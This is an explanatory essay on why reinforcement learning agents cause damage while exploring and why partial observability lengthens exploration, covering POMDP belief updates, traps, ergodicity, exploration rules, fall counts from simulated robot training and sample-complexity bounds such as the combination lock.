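# Damage done by reinforcement learning agents while exploring, and why partial observability makes it worse

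## How a reinforcement learning agent learns, and what it means not to see everything

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment. After each action it receives an observation and a number called the reward, and over time it adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Engineers have applied the method to robots, driving and games, and now also use it to train language models to operate software. An agent that learns this way must sometimes take actions whose results it does not yet know, and some of those actions do lasting damage. Research on preventing this damage is called safe exploration. Most of its theory was developed for agents that see everything relevant about their situation, but a machine working in a real building or on a real computer network seldom does.

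### Learning from reward

*Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, illustrates the loop with a short example. An agent in state 65 has four possible actions and takes the second. It receives a reward of 7 and lands in state 15. There it takes the first action, receives −4 and returns to state 65. It takes the second action again, but now receives 5 and lands in state 44. The same action in the same state had a different result because environments can be random. The agent was never told which action would have been best. Unlike a program that learns from labelled examples, which gets the correct answer along with every mistake, a reinforcement learner gets only the consequences of what it did. It can therefore compare two actions only after trying both, unless it has some other source of knowledge.

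An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the sum of future rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 now if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. Later harm is discounted in the same way, if the reward includes it at all.

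Many tasks are divided into episodes. An episode is one run from start to end, after which the environment returns to a starting state and the agent tries again. In a simulator, the reset is complete and takes almost no effort. With physical equipment, a person has to do the reset and can only put back what they know has moved.

At every step the agent chooses between using what it has learned and exploring, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their effects. The textbook case is a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. If one machine has paid well so far, the player must decide whether to stay with it or test the others. Testing is worth more the longer the game will last, because a player who finds a better machine can use it for the rest of the game.

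Under a common rule, ε-greedy, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward most of the time and a random action with probability ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the lower-rated action 5% of the time, whether the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. The agent therefore tries an apparently terrible action as often as one nearly tied for best. An alternative, Boltzmann exploration, weights actions by their estimated reward. In Murphy's comparison of the two rules, the agent using Boltzmann exploration takes the lower-rated action 45% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second. This is often safer, but it relies on the estimates, and the estimate for an action the agent has never taken is little more than a guess.

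### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four things:

- a set S of states, where a state is everything about the environment that bears on what happens next;
- a set A of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
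- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, the past adds nothing to a prediction of the next state or reward. In an MDP the agent also sees the present state exactly, though it may be very unsure where an action will lead. A policy can therefore be a table with one action per state.

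In planning, the agent is given T and R and can compute the best policy without taking any actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know T and R, which is the only reason it needs to explore.

### Hidden state

An environment is partially observable if the agent's observations do not show the whole state. The part they do not show is called hidden state. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it. A view of a door might belong to many different places, each requiring a different action. This problem is called perceptual aliasing.

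The standard model here is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an MDP and adds a set of possible observations and the observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), the chance of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′. An MDP is the special case in which the observation identifies the state.

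A policy that maps the latest observation straight to an action does badly in such an environment, because it must do the same thing in every place that looks the same. The agent needs memory. The tidy way to organise that memory is a belief, written b, which assigns to each state s the probability b(s) that the environment is in it, given all past actions and observations. After taking action a and observing o, the agent computes a new belief b′ as follows:

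b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right gives the predicted chance that the environment is now in s′. For every state s the environment might have been in, it adds the chance that the environment was in s and moved to s′. The factor in front corrects this prediction by how likely the agent's latest observation is in s′. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent applies Bayes' rule in this way at every step.

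Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four squares in a row, with a goal on the third. The other three squares look identical. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and a robot that runs into the end of the corridor stays put. The robot starts with a belief of one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. Had it started on square 2, it would very probably be on the goal by now, so its belief in squares 1, 2 and 4 changes to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly confident that it is at the far right, but as long as moves can fail, this kind of evidence can never rule out the far left.

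For some purposes, it is enough to know the belief support, which is the set of states that are still possible given the agent's history, without their probabilities. In the corridor, the belief support is always squares 1, 2 and 4, however unequal their probabilities become.

A correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to choosing well. But the update formula uses T and O, and Kaelbling and colleagues, who study planning rather than learning, assume that the agent has a complete and correct model of both. A learning agent lacks that model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) calls it a strong assumption that the probabilities are known, and uses the belief support because it requires only a list of which transitions and observations are possible. A learning agent may therefore know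 neither which state it is in nor how the environment works, and not knowing one makes the other harder to work out.

Even with a perfect model, exact solutions can be computed only for small problems, so practical agents approximate. Some act on the last few observations, while others use a recurrent neural network, which compresses the history into a running summary. Murphy notes that such networks often perform well but typically do not plan actions to gather information, since they do not explicitly represent uncertainty. This is a safety weakness because the cautious action is often to check first.

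The POMDP model does not separate actions that change the world from actions that only observe it. Nearly every action does some of both. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives forward and learns from the resulting crash that it was in a dead end, so the crash is both a useful observation and the damage.

All of this applies to language models as well as robots. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier training of language models as a one-step problem, in which the model answers a prompt and receives a score, and the episode ends. A language model working as an agent acts over many steps in an environment it sees only in part, so the paper models its training as a POMDP. Besides writing text, the agent can take actions that fetch information, such as a web search, or that change the environment,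 such as a command that deletes a directory when the agent may have seen very little of what was in it.

### Kinds of damage

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) defines an error state as one that ends the agent's control with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or any external entities. When a learning helicopter crashes, it damages itself and can earn no more reward. If it survived or received a replacement body, it could learn from that loss to fly differently. Damage to the surroundings, however, may not affect the reward at all. In a standard example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because the reward depends only on the box. The broken vase is a side effect, a change that the task did not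 require and the reward does not count.

Damage also differs in whether anyone can undo it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, count a side effect as reversible if either the agent or someone else can put it right. Nobody can repair a broken vase, but marks on a wall can be painted over, even if the robot that made them may need a person to do it. Saisubramanian and colleagues list observability as a separate property, and add that an agent may observe a scratch without recognising it as unwanted. The two properties interact because someone has to know about damage before they can repair it.

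A trap is an extreme case of irreversibility, a state or group of states from which the agent cannot return to the rest. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives about the smallest possible example. In the first state, action a earns a reward of 1 and changes nothing. Action b leads to a second state, where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does. Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once entered, forces the agent to fall behind the best policy by an amount that grows in proportion to time. The two definitions usually pick out the same states. They differ in an example that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) takes from earlier work by Marcus Hutter, where one action leads to "hell", with reward 0 forever, and the other to "heaven", with reward 1 forever. Both are traps under the first definition because the agent can leave neither, but only hell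 is a trap under Kosoy's, because an agent in heaven does not fall behind the best policy.

An environment without traps is ergodic. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define this to mean that, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Informally, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) uses the term more strictly, for an MDP in which every policy keeps the agent circulating through a single connected set of states, and calls the looser property "communicating". The looser sense matters for damage because the issue is whether a way back exists. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) calls a non-ergodic environment dangerous if the agent never becomes permanently safe from destruction.

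A way back is of little use to an agent that does not know it. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a case with two equally likely maps that contain different routes home from a certain state. Going to that state is unsafe because the agent does not know which route will work, even though a return policy certainly exists. Whether an environment is ergodic also depends on what the modeller includes in the state. A robot that has broken a vase can still drive to every corner of the room, so its environment is ergodic if the state records only floor position. The environment is no longer ergodic if the state also includes the condition of the vase, because the robot cannot undo the break.

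### A pump, a pipe and a storeroom

For example, a controller might operate a pump. Each time there is water to move, it can run the pump, wait, or inspect the pipe before deciding. The pipe has a 20% chance of being blocked each time, regardless of what happened before, and the gauge reads the same either way. Running the pump earns a reward of 10 whether or not the pipe is blocked. If it is blocked, however, the water floods a storeroom that has no sensor, which costs the owner 100. An inspection costs 1, does not change the pipe, and gives the right answer 85% of the time.

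| Action | Controller's reward | Owner's loss, pipe clear | Owner's loss, pipe blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers follow the "tiger problem" of Kaelbling and colleagues, in which an agent faces two closed doors with a tiger behind one. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and is right 85% of the time. In the pump example, the pipe is usually clear, whereas the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. A more important difference is that the agent that meets the tiger receives the −100 as part of its own reward, while the pump controller never does, and the loss falls on the owner. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that most reinforcement learning systems assume, as the tiger problem does, that the agent receives its reward directly,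 even where it sees only part of the rest of the environment.

In POMDP terms, the hidden state is the condition of the pipe and the storeroom, and the observations are the gauge reading and the result of any inspection. A flood damages the surroundings but not the controller. After finding the water, the owner can pay to reverse the damage. The controller goes on to the next occasion as if nothing had happened, so the flood is not a trap for it.

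A controller that has to learn its job starts without the figures in the table. It needs more trials when it cannot see the pipe than when it can. A situation that will end in a flood can look, beforehand, just like one that will not, and if the storeroom does flood, nothing in the controller's experience may ever show it.

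## How trying unknown actions does damage even when everything is visible

Suppose the pump controller could observe both the pipe and the storeroom, and a flood reduced its reward. It would still have to learn what happens when the pump runs against a blockage. If it can learn only by trial and error, it learns this by flooding the storeroom. This part of the risk does not come from hidden state, and its size depends a good deal on how the agent explores and for how long.

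### Random, optimistic and single-minded exploration

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues pointed out that purely random, ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration are all unsafe because they choose actions at least partly by chance. They therefore have some probability of choosing a harmful action.

Their simulated gas turbine shows that damage may come with little warning. The state consists of the fuel level f and the "humming" h, a vibration in the combustion chamber that can wreck the turbine. The agent sees both exactly. At each step it can lower the fuel level by 0.05, keep it the same, or raise it by 0.05. The humming then changes from h to 2fh, or to f/5 if that is larger, where f is the new fuel level. So the humming grows when the fuel level is above 0.5 and dies down when it is below 0.5. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², which is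 higher for more power and lower for more humming. A reward below −1 counts as damage.

Suppose an agent starts with fuel f = 0.5 and humming h = 0.1, and raises the fuel at every step. After seven steps the fuel is at 0.85, the humming at 0.98 and the reward at 2.86, and the agent can still turn back. An eighth increase lifts the reward to 3.14 and the humming to 1.76, and from there damage is certain. Even if the agent cuts the fuel at every later step, the humming keeps multiplying, and four steps later the reward is about −2. Hans and colleagues call a state supercritical if no policy starting from it can guarantee that damage never occurs. The agent saw the whole state throughout, but it didn't know the equations, and its reward was still rising when damage became certain.

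Other rules send the agent towards the unknown on purpose. R-max, as Moldovan and Abbeel describe it, adds a bonus to every transition the agent does not yet know well, equal to the largest reward available anywhere in the environment. Rules based on upper confidence bounds do something similar with a sliding scale. A common version gives each action a the score

Q(a) + c·√(ln t / n(a))

and takes the action with the highest score. Here Q(a) is the average reward from a so far, n(a) is how often the agent has tried it, t is the number of trials of all actions together, and c sets the strength of the bonus. An action with n(a) = 0 has an infinite score, so the agent tries everything at least once.

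Optimism of this kind is efficient when a mistake only wastes time, but it is especially dangerous when an action can lead into a trap. In Kosoy's two-state example, action b leads into the trap. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that already prefers action a takes b on 5% of steps, so it enters the trap after about twenty steps on average. An agent that follows the upper-confidence rule tries each action once before repeating either, so it is in the trap by its second step.

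Other methods commit to one plan for many steps, for example by acting for a whole episode as if a single guess about the environment were true. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested in 2016 that these could do more harm than random actions, because a bad policy chosen coherently may be "more insidious". The paper offers no experiment for this, but for the turbine we can compare how likely each kind of agent is to raise the fuel eight times in a row. With three actions and ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent that prefers to keep the fuel steady raises it with probability 1/30 at each step, so the chance of eight increases in a row is about one in 656 billion. An agent that commits for one episode to the guess "more fuel is better" makes all eight on its first attempt.

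The comparison changes if the danger is one step away, because a single random action is then enough to reach it. A coherent explorer may also need far fewer trials to learn the task. So the claim seems right for hazards that take sustained effort to reach, which probably include many of the worst ones, because engineers tend to design systems so that disaster is several steps away from normal operation.

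### Small risks over many trials

Let p be the probability of an accident in one episode. If the episodes are independent, the agent gets through one of them safely with probability 1 − p and through N of them with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one accident is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001, the chance of damage occurring at least once is about 10% after 100 episodes, 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000, so a risk that looks negligible in one episode becomes nearly certain over an ordinary training run.

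To keep the total risk of an accident over 1,000 episodes at 1%, the risk per episode, p, has to be about 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence by trial alone would take roughly 300,000 episodes without an accident, 300 times as many as the training itself.

In practice p changes as the agent learns. If the risks in successive episodes are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one accident is at most their sum. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, budget risk this way across steps. If the total allowance is ε and the run lasts T steps, each step may use ε/T. For a run with no end, the allowances have to shrink fast enough to have a finite total, for instance by halving at each step. (This ε is a probability of harm, not the ε in ε-greedy.) An agent that takes random actions at a fixed rate does not shrink its risk this way. According to a theorem in *Curiosity Killed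 or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an agent guaranteed to find the best behaviour can't stop taking risks either.

### Two doors

Many learning algorithms are proven to perform nearly as well as the best policy after a limited number of mistakes. The proofs usually assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can always get back from wherever it goes, so it can visit every part of the environment often enough to learn about it. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present this assumption as a harmless technicality, although most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much of the environment.

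In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel tested exploration with and without a requirement to be able to return home, using a simulated rover on a map of two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5, so it could easily enter places it could not leave. With a standard bonus for new information and no return requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater. It also learned less about the terrain. Over 15,000 steps, it reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 on the paper's entropy scale, compared with 7,680 for a rover that had to keep a 98% chance of getting home.

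Even a cleverer algorithm would need such an assumption, as the heaven-and-hell example shows. An agent faces two doors that look the same. One leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step, and the other leads to hell, where it is 0. The reward for staying outside is also 0.

Suppose the agent opens the left door with probability q and the right door otherwise. If the good door is on the right, the agent loses an average of q per step compared with an agent that knows which door is good. If the good door is on the left, it loses 1 − q. At least one of these losses is one half or more, so every algorithm has an expected loss of at least N/2 over N steps in at least one arrangement of the doors, and this grows without limit as N increases. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected loss of exactly N/2 in both arrangements, while one that refuses to choose loses N in both.

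An agent that must choose between doors that open from only one side cannot undo a wrong choice. It already sees everything about its present state, so better sensors would not help. It doesn't know where the doors lead, and it can find out only by going through one. If the doors opened from both sides, a wrong choice would waste a few steps once, and the agent could guarantee a bounded loss.

To avoid this damage, an agent needs information from a source other than trying the action. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Very little prior knowledge is enough to see that the book is safer. Most real problems have some safer source of information, though the door problem does not. Engineers often supply the information by hard-coding the dangers they know about. For instance, a learning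 helicopter might have a fixed routine that takes over near the ground and makes it climb. According to the paper, this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance, but probably no one could write such a list for an agent running a power grid.

Most of the paper's other suggestions also bring in outside knowledge. The agent can learn from an expert's demonstrations, practise in a simulator, stay within a region that someone knows is safe, rely on a trusted policy to rescue it, or ask a person. The exception is changing the objective to give rare disasters more weight. That can help an agent that has some reason to expect a disaster, but it doesn't help at the doors, where both choices look equally risky.

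### When one accident does not teach the lesson

An agent can repeat an accident it had learned to avoid. Modern agents mostly use neural networks, which store their estimates of each action's value for all states in the same set of weights, so training on one situation can shift the estimates for another. A table with a separate entry for each state and action can prevent such repeats, at least where outcomes are not random, because a very low entry stays low until the agent tries the action again.

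Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, described how an agent can forget how to avoid a disaster. As the agent gets better at avoiding it, examples of the disaster become rare in the recent experience used to train its network. The network's estimates near the danger become less accurate, the agent returns there, and the disaster happens again. They found this cycle even in toy problems. To prevent it, they trained a second network to predict whether a disaster is only a few steps away, and used its output to lower the value of dangerous states. This "intrinsic fear" gave better results on the toy problems and on some Atari games, but it works only after the agent has had some disasters to train on.

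Later work has also found repeated accidents. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an unprotected agent kept falling into lava throughout training, even though it reached a reasonable reward. In a second world, the agent never learned to escape an adversary that chased it, and it was caught steadily more often. Neither result proves forgetting, because an agent could also keep having accidents if it continued to explore or if its reward made the lava worth risking.

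*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learned too much from their accidents. The agent moved around a small island on a grid and saw an image of the whole grid. Stepping into the water brought a penalty and ended the episode. After some early drownings, the network gave low values to nearly every state, including safe ones, and the agent ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares near its starting point. When Mani and colleagues gave the agent each square's distance from the water, it learned to reach the goal. An agent can therefore learn too little or too much from an accident, in both cases because the network doesn't confine the lesson to the places where it applies.

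### Counts from training runs

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) counted every fall while three simulated robots learned to move. A fall means that the robot lost its balance badly enough to end the episode. The robots were HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane; Ant, which has four legs; and Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot. HalfCheetah and Ant are modified versions of standard test problems. The baseline learner was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, with no safety constraint or rescue mechanism. The fall counts are averages over ten training runs.

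| Robot | Training steps | Falls during training | Steps per fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8 million | 3,899 | about 2,050 |
| Ant | 8 million | 37,600 | about 210 |
| Go1 | 16 million | 17,458 | about 920 |

Even after these falls, the agents did not always learn the task. The Ant agent finished with an average reward of 259, and success required 2,250. Thousands of falls would destroy a physical robot many times over.

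A controller that took over whenever the robot began to lose its balance cut the falls to about 15, 866 and 830. But training that controller beforehand also caused falls. If those count against a single run, the reduction on Ant shrinks from 43-fold to twofold.

Adding a safety constraint to training does not always prevent damage. Go1 fell 37,364 times when trained with constrained policy optimisation, more than twice as often as with plain PPO. Mani and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen, using four algorithms designed to respect safety limits, and the hand dropped the pen between 5,752 and 9,100 times on average.

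*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of test problems for safe exploration. The paper compares four methods of training a simulated car on two tasks, with five runs per method. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other, it had to circle quickly inside the wall. An unconstrained learner had the most violations on the circling task and the second most on the goal task. Its violations became rarer during training because each one ended the episode, and the agent lost whatever reward it could still have earned.

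An agent can keep committing a violation after it has finished learning if the violation barely lowers its reward. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), an ordinary agent learning to drive a simulated car spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best performance. Even at its best, it drove on the grass some of the time, because its training had maximised reward, not time on the road. Counts like these therefore include both accidents that happen because the agent hasn't yet learned what its actions do and damage that it has no reason to avoid. The mix depends on the task, and on two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, even unconstrained PPO finished within the safety limit.

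## Why incomplete observations make the exploration phase longer

The chance of at least one accident, 1 − (1 − p)^N, rises with both the risk p in each episode and the number of episodes N. An agent that needs more episodes to learn its task therefore has more chances to damage itself or its surroundings, even if no single episode becomes riskier. The number of episodes needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the episode's length when the agent sees the state, but it can grow exponentially when the state is hidden. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives exponential growth as the general result when nothing more is known about the environment.

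### The combination lock

The standard proof uses an environment that works like a combination lock. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) introduced the original, and *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a slightly simpler version. An episode has H steps, with A possible actions at each. The environment has a good state and a bad state, and it starts in the good one. At each of the first H − 1 steps, exactly one action keeps the environment in the good state. Any other action moves it to the bad state, where it stays until the episode ends. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the environment is still in the good state at the last step, and 0 otherwise. The two states look identical to the agent until that last step.

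Nothing in this environment is random, and the agent can remember everything it has done. If it knew the code, it could work out the state at every step without any sensor. But it doesn't, so its memory contains its actions and not their effects.

An agent that gets eight of nine actions right sees the same observations, and receives the same reward of 0, as one that gets all nine wrong. A failed episode therefore rules out only the sequence the agent tried. There are A^(H−1) possible sequences, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of the untried ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that their lock is equivalent to a row of slot machines, one for each sequence, and that only one machine pays better than the others, so the agent can do no better than search through them.

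In general, any algorithm needs at least A^Ω(H) episodes to find a near-optimal policy with probability at least one half. Ω(H) means "at least some constant times H", where H is the episode length, so the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with H. The agent lacks information, so more memory or a faster computer would not help.

With A = 4 and H = 10, the agent has nine choices to get right. If it can see the state, it notices each wrong action immediately and can rule it out for that step. It makes at most three wrong tries at each of the nine steps, so it succeeds after at most 27 failed episodes. If the state is hidden, it has to search through all 4^9 = 262,144 possible sequences of actions, which takes about 131,000 tries on average.

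| Steps per episode | Episodes needed if the state is visible (at most) | Possible sequences | Episodes needed if the state is hidden (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 256 | about 129 |
| 10 | 28 | 262,144 | about 131,000 |
| 20 | 58 | 275 billion | about 137 billion |

Each extra step adds at most three episodes in the visible version but multiplies the number of episodes by four in the hidden one. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026), a paper about training language models, compares the two cases to a chain and a tree. An agent that knows the state has to explore a chain with one link per step, while an agent that has only its history of actions has to explore a tree that splits at every step into one branch for each possible action.

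Krishnamurthy and colleagues' lock is harder still because its reward is random. The right sequence gives a reward with probability ½ + ε and every other sequence with probability ½, so a single reward isn't enough to identify the right sequence. The agent has to try sequences repeatedly, and needs on the order of A^H/ε² episodes. (The exponent is H because in this version the last action matters too.) With 262,144 sequences and ε = 0.1, the constants in their proof imply that an agent limited to 364,000 episodes will identify the right sequence less than two thirds of the time.

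Suppose that one episode in 10,000 causes an accident, whether or not the agent can see the state. The chance of any accident over 28 episodes is about 0.3%, while the expected number over 131,000 episodes is about 13. The chance of no accidents in the longer search is just under 4%, mostly because the agent might find the code early.

The accident rate in this calculation is an added assumption. The theorems concern the number of episodes, not harm, and the only penalty for a failed attempt at the lock is the missing reward. More episodes matter for safety because they give the agent more chances to cause harm. In a simulator where every episode is harmless, 131,000 of them take only time, but even 28 may be too many if a single mistake is fatal. Using the same accident rate for both versions may also understate the harm when the agent cannot see the state, since it may have more accidents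 per episode as well as more episodes. The theorems also assume that the whole environment, including the part nobody can see, returns to its starting condition after each episode, whereas a flooded storeroom would stay flooded when the next one began.

### When the observations reveal something

The typical case can be better than the exponential worst case. Liu and colleagues call environments like the lock pathological, and most machines give some sign of trouble before the end of the job. How much harder hidden state makes a given task is partly an empirical question, and Carr and colleagues have compared visible and hidden versions of six tasks. Theory can also identify which properties of an environment rule out the exponential worst case.

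The best-known condition concerns the observation matrix, a table of the probabilities O(o | s) with a row for each observation and a column for each state. In the lock, the columns for the good and bad states are identical until the last step. But requiring all the columns to differ isn't enough. Suppose a sensor always reads "high" in one state, always reads "low" in a second, and reads either with equal probability in a third. The columns all differ, but at any one step the readings have the same probabilities in the third state as when the first two states are equally likely.

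Liu and colleagues call an environment with S states weakly revealing if, at every step, the S-th largest singular value of the observation matrix is at least some positive number α. This singular value measures how much of the difference between two beliefs about the state shows up in the agent's observations in the worst case. If it is zero at some step, two different beliefs give every observation at that step the same probability. The condition can hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as states.

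The pump controller's inspections are right 85% of the time. If it automatically received an inspection result at every step, its observation matrix for the pipe would have 0.85 on the diagonal and 0.15 elsewhere, and the smaller singular value would be 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. That value would be 0.1 for a test that is right 55% of the time and 0.02 for one that is right 51% of the time. The gauge reads the same whatever the pipe's condition, so the smaller singular value for the gauge alone is zero.

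For weakly revealing environments, Liu and colleagues proposed an algorithm called optimistic maximum likelihood estimation, or OMLE. The agent starts with every possible model of the environment that satisfies the condition, where a model consists of the transition probabilities, the observation probabilities and the starting probabilities. It then repeats three steps:

1. It keeps the models that explain all its past episodes nearly as well as the best-fitting model does.
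2. Among these, it finds the model under which some policy would earn the highest reward.
3. It follows that policy for one episode and adds the result to its data.

If the policy does as well as the model predicted, the agent has found a good policy. If it doesn't, the new data make that model less plausible, and the agent eventually drops it.

The guarantee limits the agent's regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with an agent that followed the best policy from the start. With high probability, the regret over K episodes is at most √K times a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the episode length H and 1/α (ignoring logarithmic factors), so the bound no longer grows exponentially with H. The bound on the average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

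OMLE is hard to use in practice because a direct implementation would take exponential computing time. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs*, proposed a method that is easier to implement and has a similar guarantee on average over the agent's prior beliefs. The agent draws one model at random, weighted by its current plausibility, and acts for a whole episode as if that model were true. Both methods inherit the dangers of their underlying exploration rules. OMLE's optimism can lead the agent into a trap, and an agent using posterior sampling can take a long series of wrong actions.

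Liu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can entirely avoid the dependence on 1/α. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* that in the worst case the number of episodes needed grows at least in proportion to 1/α², as it does in the best known upper bound. Replacing a test that is right 55% of the time with one that is right 51% of the time reduces α by a factor of five, and so multiplies the bound by 25. An environment can therefore be weakly revealing in the formal sense and still take far too long to learn. OMLE also needs a value for α before it starts, so somebody has to know in advance how informative the sensors are about things they do not directly show.

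More recent results extend these guarantees to new settings but still require informative observations. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) covers an agent that runs continuously, without episodes, and already knows how its observations depend on the state. The agent's regret over T steps grows roughly as √T. The proof assumes that the environment is weakly revealing and that it keeps circulating among its states under the agent's policy. The second assumption excludes traps, so the theorem doesn't apply to the environments where exploration is most dangerous. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends the optimistic approach to games against an opponent that adapts to the learner. The regret again grows as √T, and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on that rate even when the observations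 reveal the state completely, so hidden state doesn't account for all of the regret.

### When the evidence takes several steps to appear

Sometimes a series of observations can distinguish two states that a single observation cannot. A robot may not be able to see whether a door is locked, but it can find out by trying to push it open. Liu and colleagues cover such cases with a multi-step version of their condition. It uses a larger matrix, which gives the probability of every series of m observations for each state and each choice of the m − 1 actions in between. If the relevant singular value of this matrix is at least α, a modified OMLE can learn a near-optimal policy, but the bound now includes a factor that grows as a power of A^m.

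Most of that factor is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues constructed environments in which any algorithm needs on the order of A^(m−1) episodes, and Chen and colleagues collected bounds that put the worst case between A^(m−1) and A^m. With four actions, A^(m−1) is 16 if the evidence takes three steps to appear, 1,024 if it takes six, and 262,144 if it takes ten, which is as many episodes as the lock requires. The important quantity is therefore the delay between a mistake and the first sign of it. Adding a sensor that reveals a mistake within three steps instead of ten may save the agent a very large number of episodes.

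The modified algorithm gets its information in a way that is dangerous outside a simulator. After choosing an optimistic policy, the agent runs a set of episodes, one for each h from 0 to H − m. In each episode, it follows the policy for the first h steps and then takes uniformly random actions until the end. The random actions help it find out which hidden states the policy leads to. With H = 10 and m = 3, each round has eight episodes with 80 actions in all, and 52 of them (65%) are random, compared with 10% for an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1.

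The difference is large for a hazard like the gas turbine, where eight fuel increases in a row were enough to doom the machine. An agent that picks uniformly among the three actions has a one in 6,561 chance of choosing those eight increases, compared with about one in 656 billion for the ε-greedy agent.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random actions have a drawback, though they measure it in lost reward. If the agent keeps running the algorithm, its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K, so its average performance never approaches the best possible. If it instead explores for a limited time and then keeps the policy it has found, its regret grows roughly as K^(2/3). Chen and colleagues proved that in the worst case no algorithm can beat this rate while keeping its other requirements polynomial. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, K^(2/3) is 10,000 whereas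 √K is 1,000. The agent can learn about the state while doing what currently looks best if one observation is informative enough, but if it has to act to find out, it must use some episodes for actions that are worth taking only for the information.

### Seeing part of the state

Letting the agent check part of the hidden state may not shorten exploration. *Theoretical Hardness and Tractability of POMDPs in RL with Partial Online State Information* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) studies an agent that, at every step, chooses some of the state's components, though never all, and sees their exact values. In the worst case, the agent still needs on the order of A^H/ε² episodes, the same order as if it had seen none of them.

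Two lamps, each red or green, can illustrate the counterexample. The lamps match in the good condition and differ in the bad one, and the agent can look at only one lamp per step. Each lamp is red half the time in both conditions, so looking at one gives no information about the condition. Looking at the other lamp at the next step doesn't help, because the colours are drawn afresh in between. More single-lamp readings, however accurate, don't help either, because the agent would have to see both lamps at once to tell the conditions apart.

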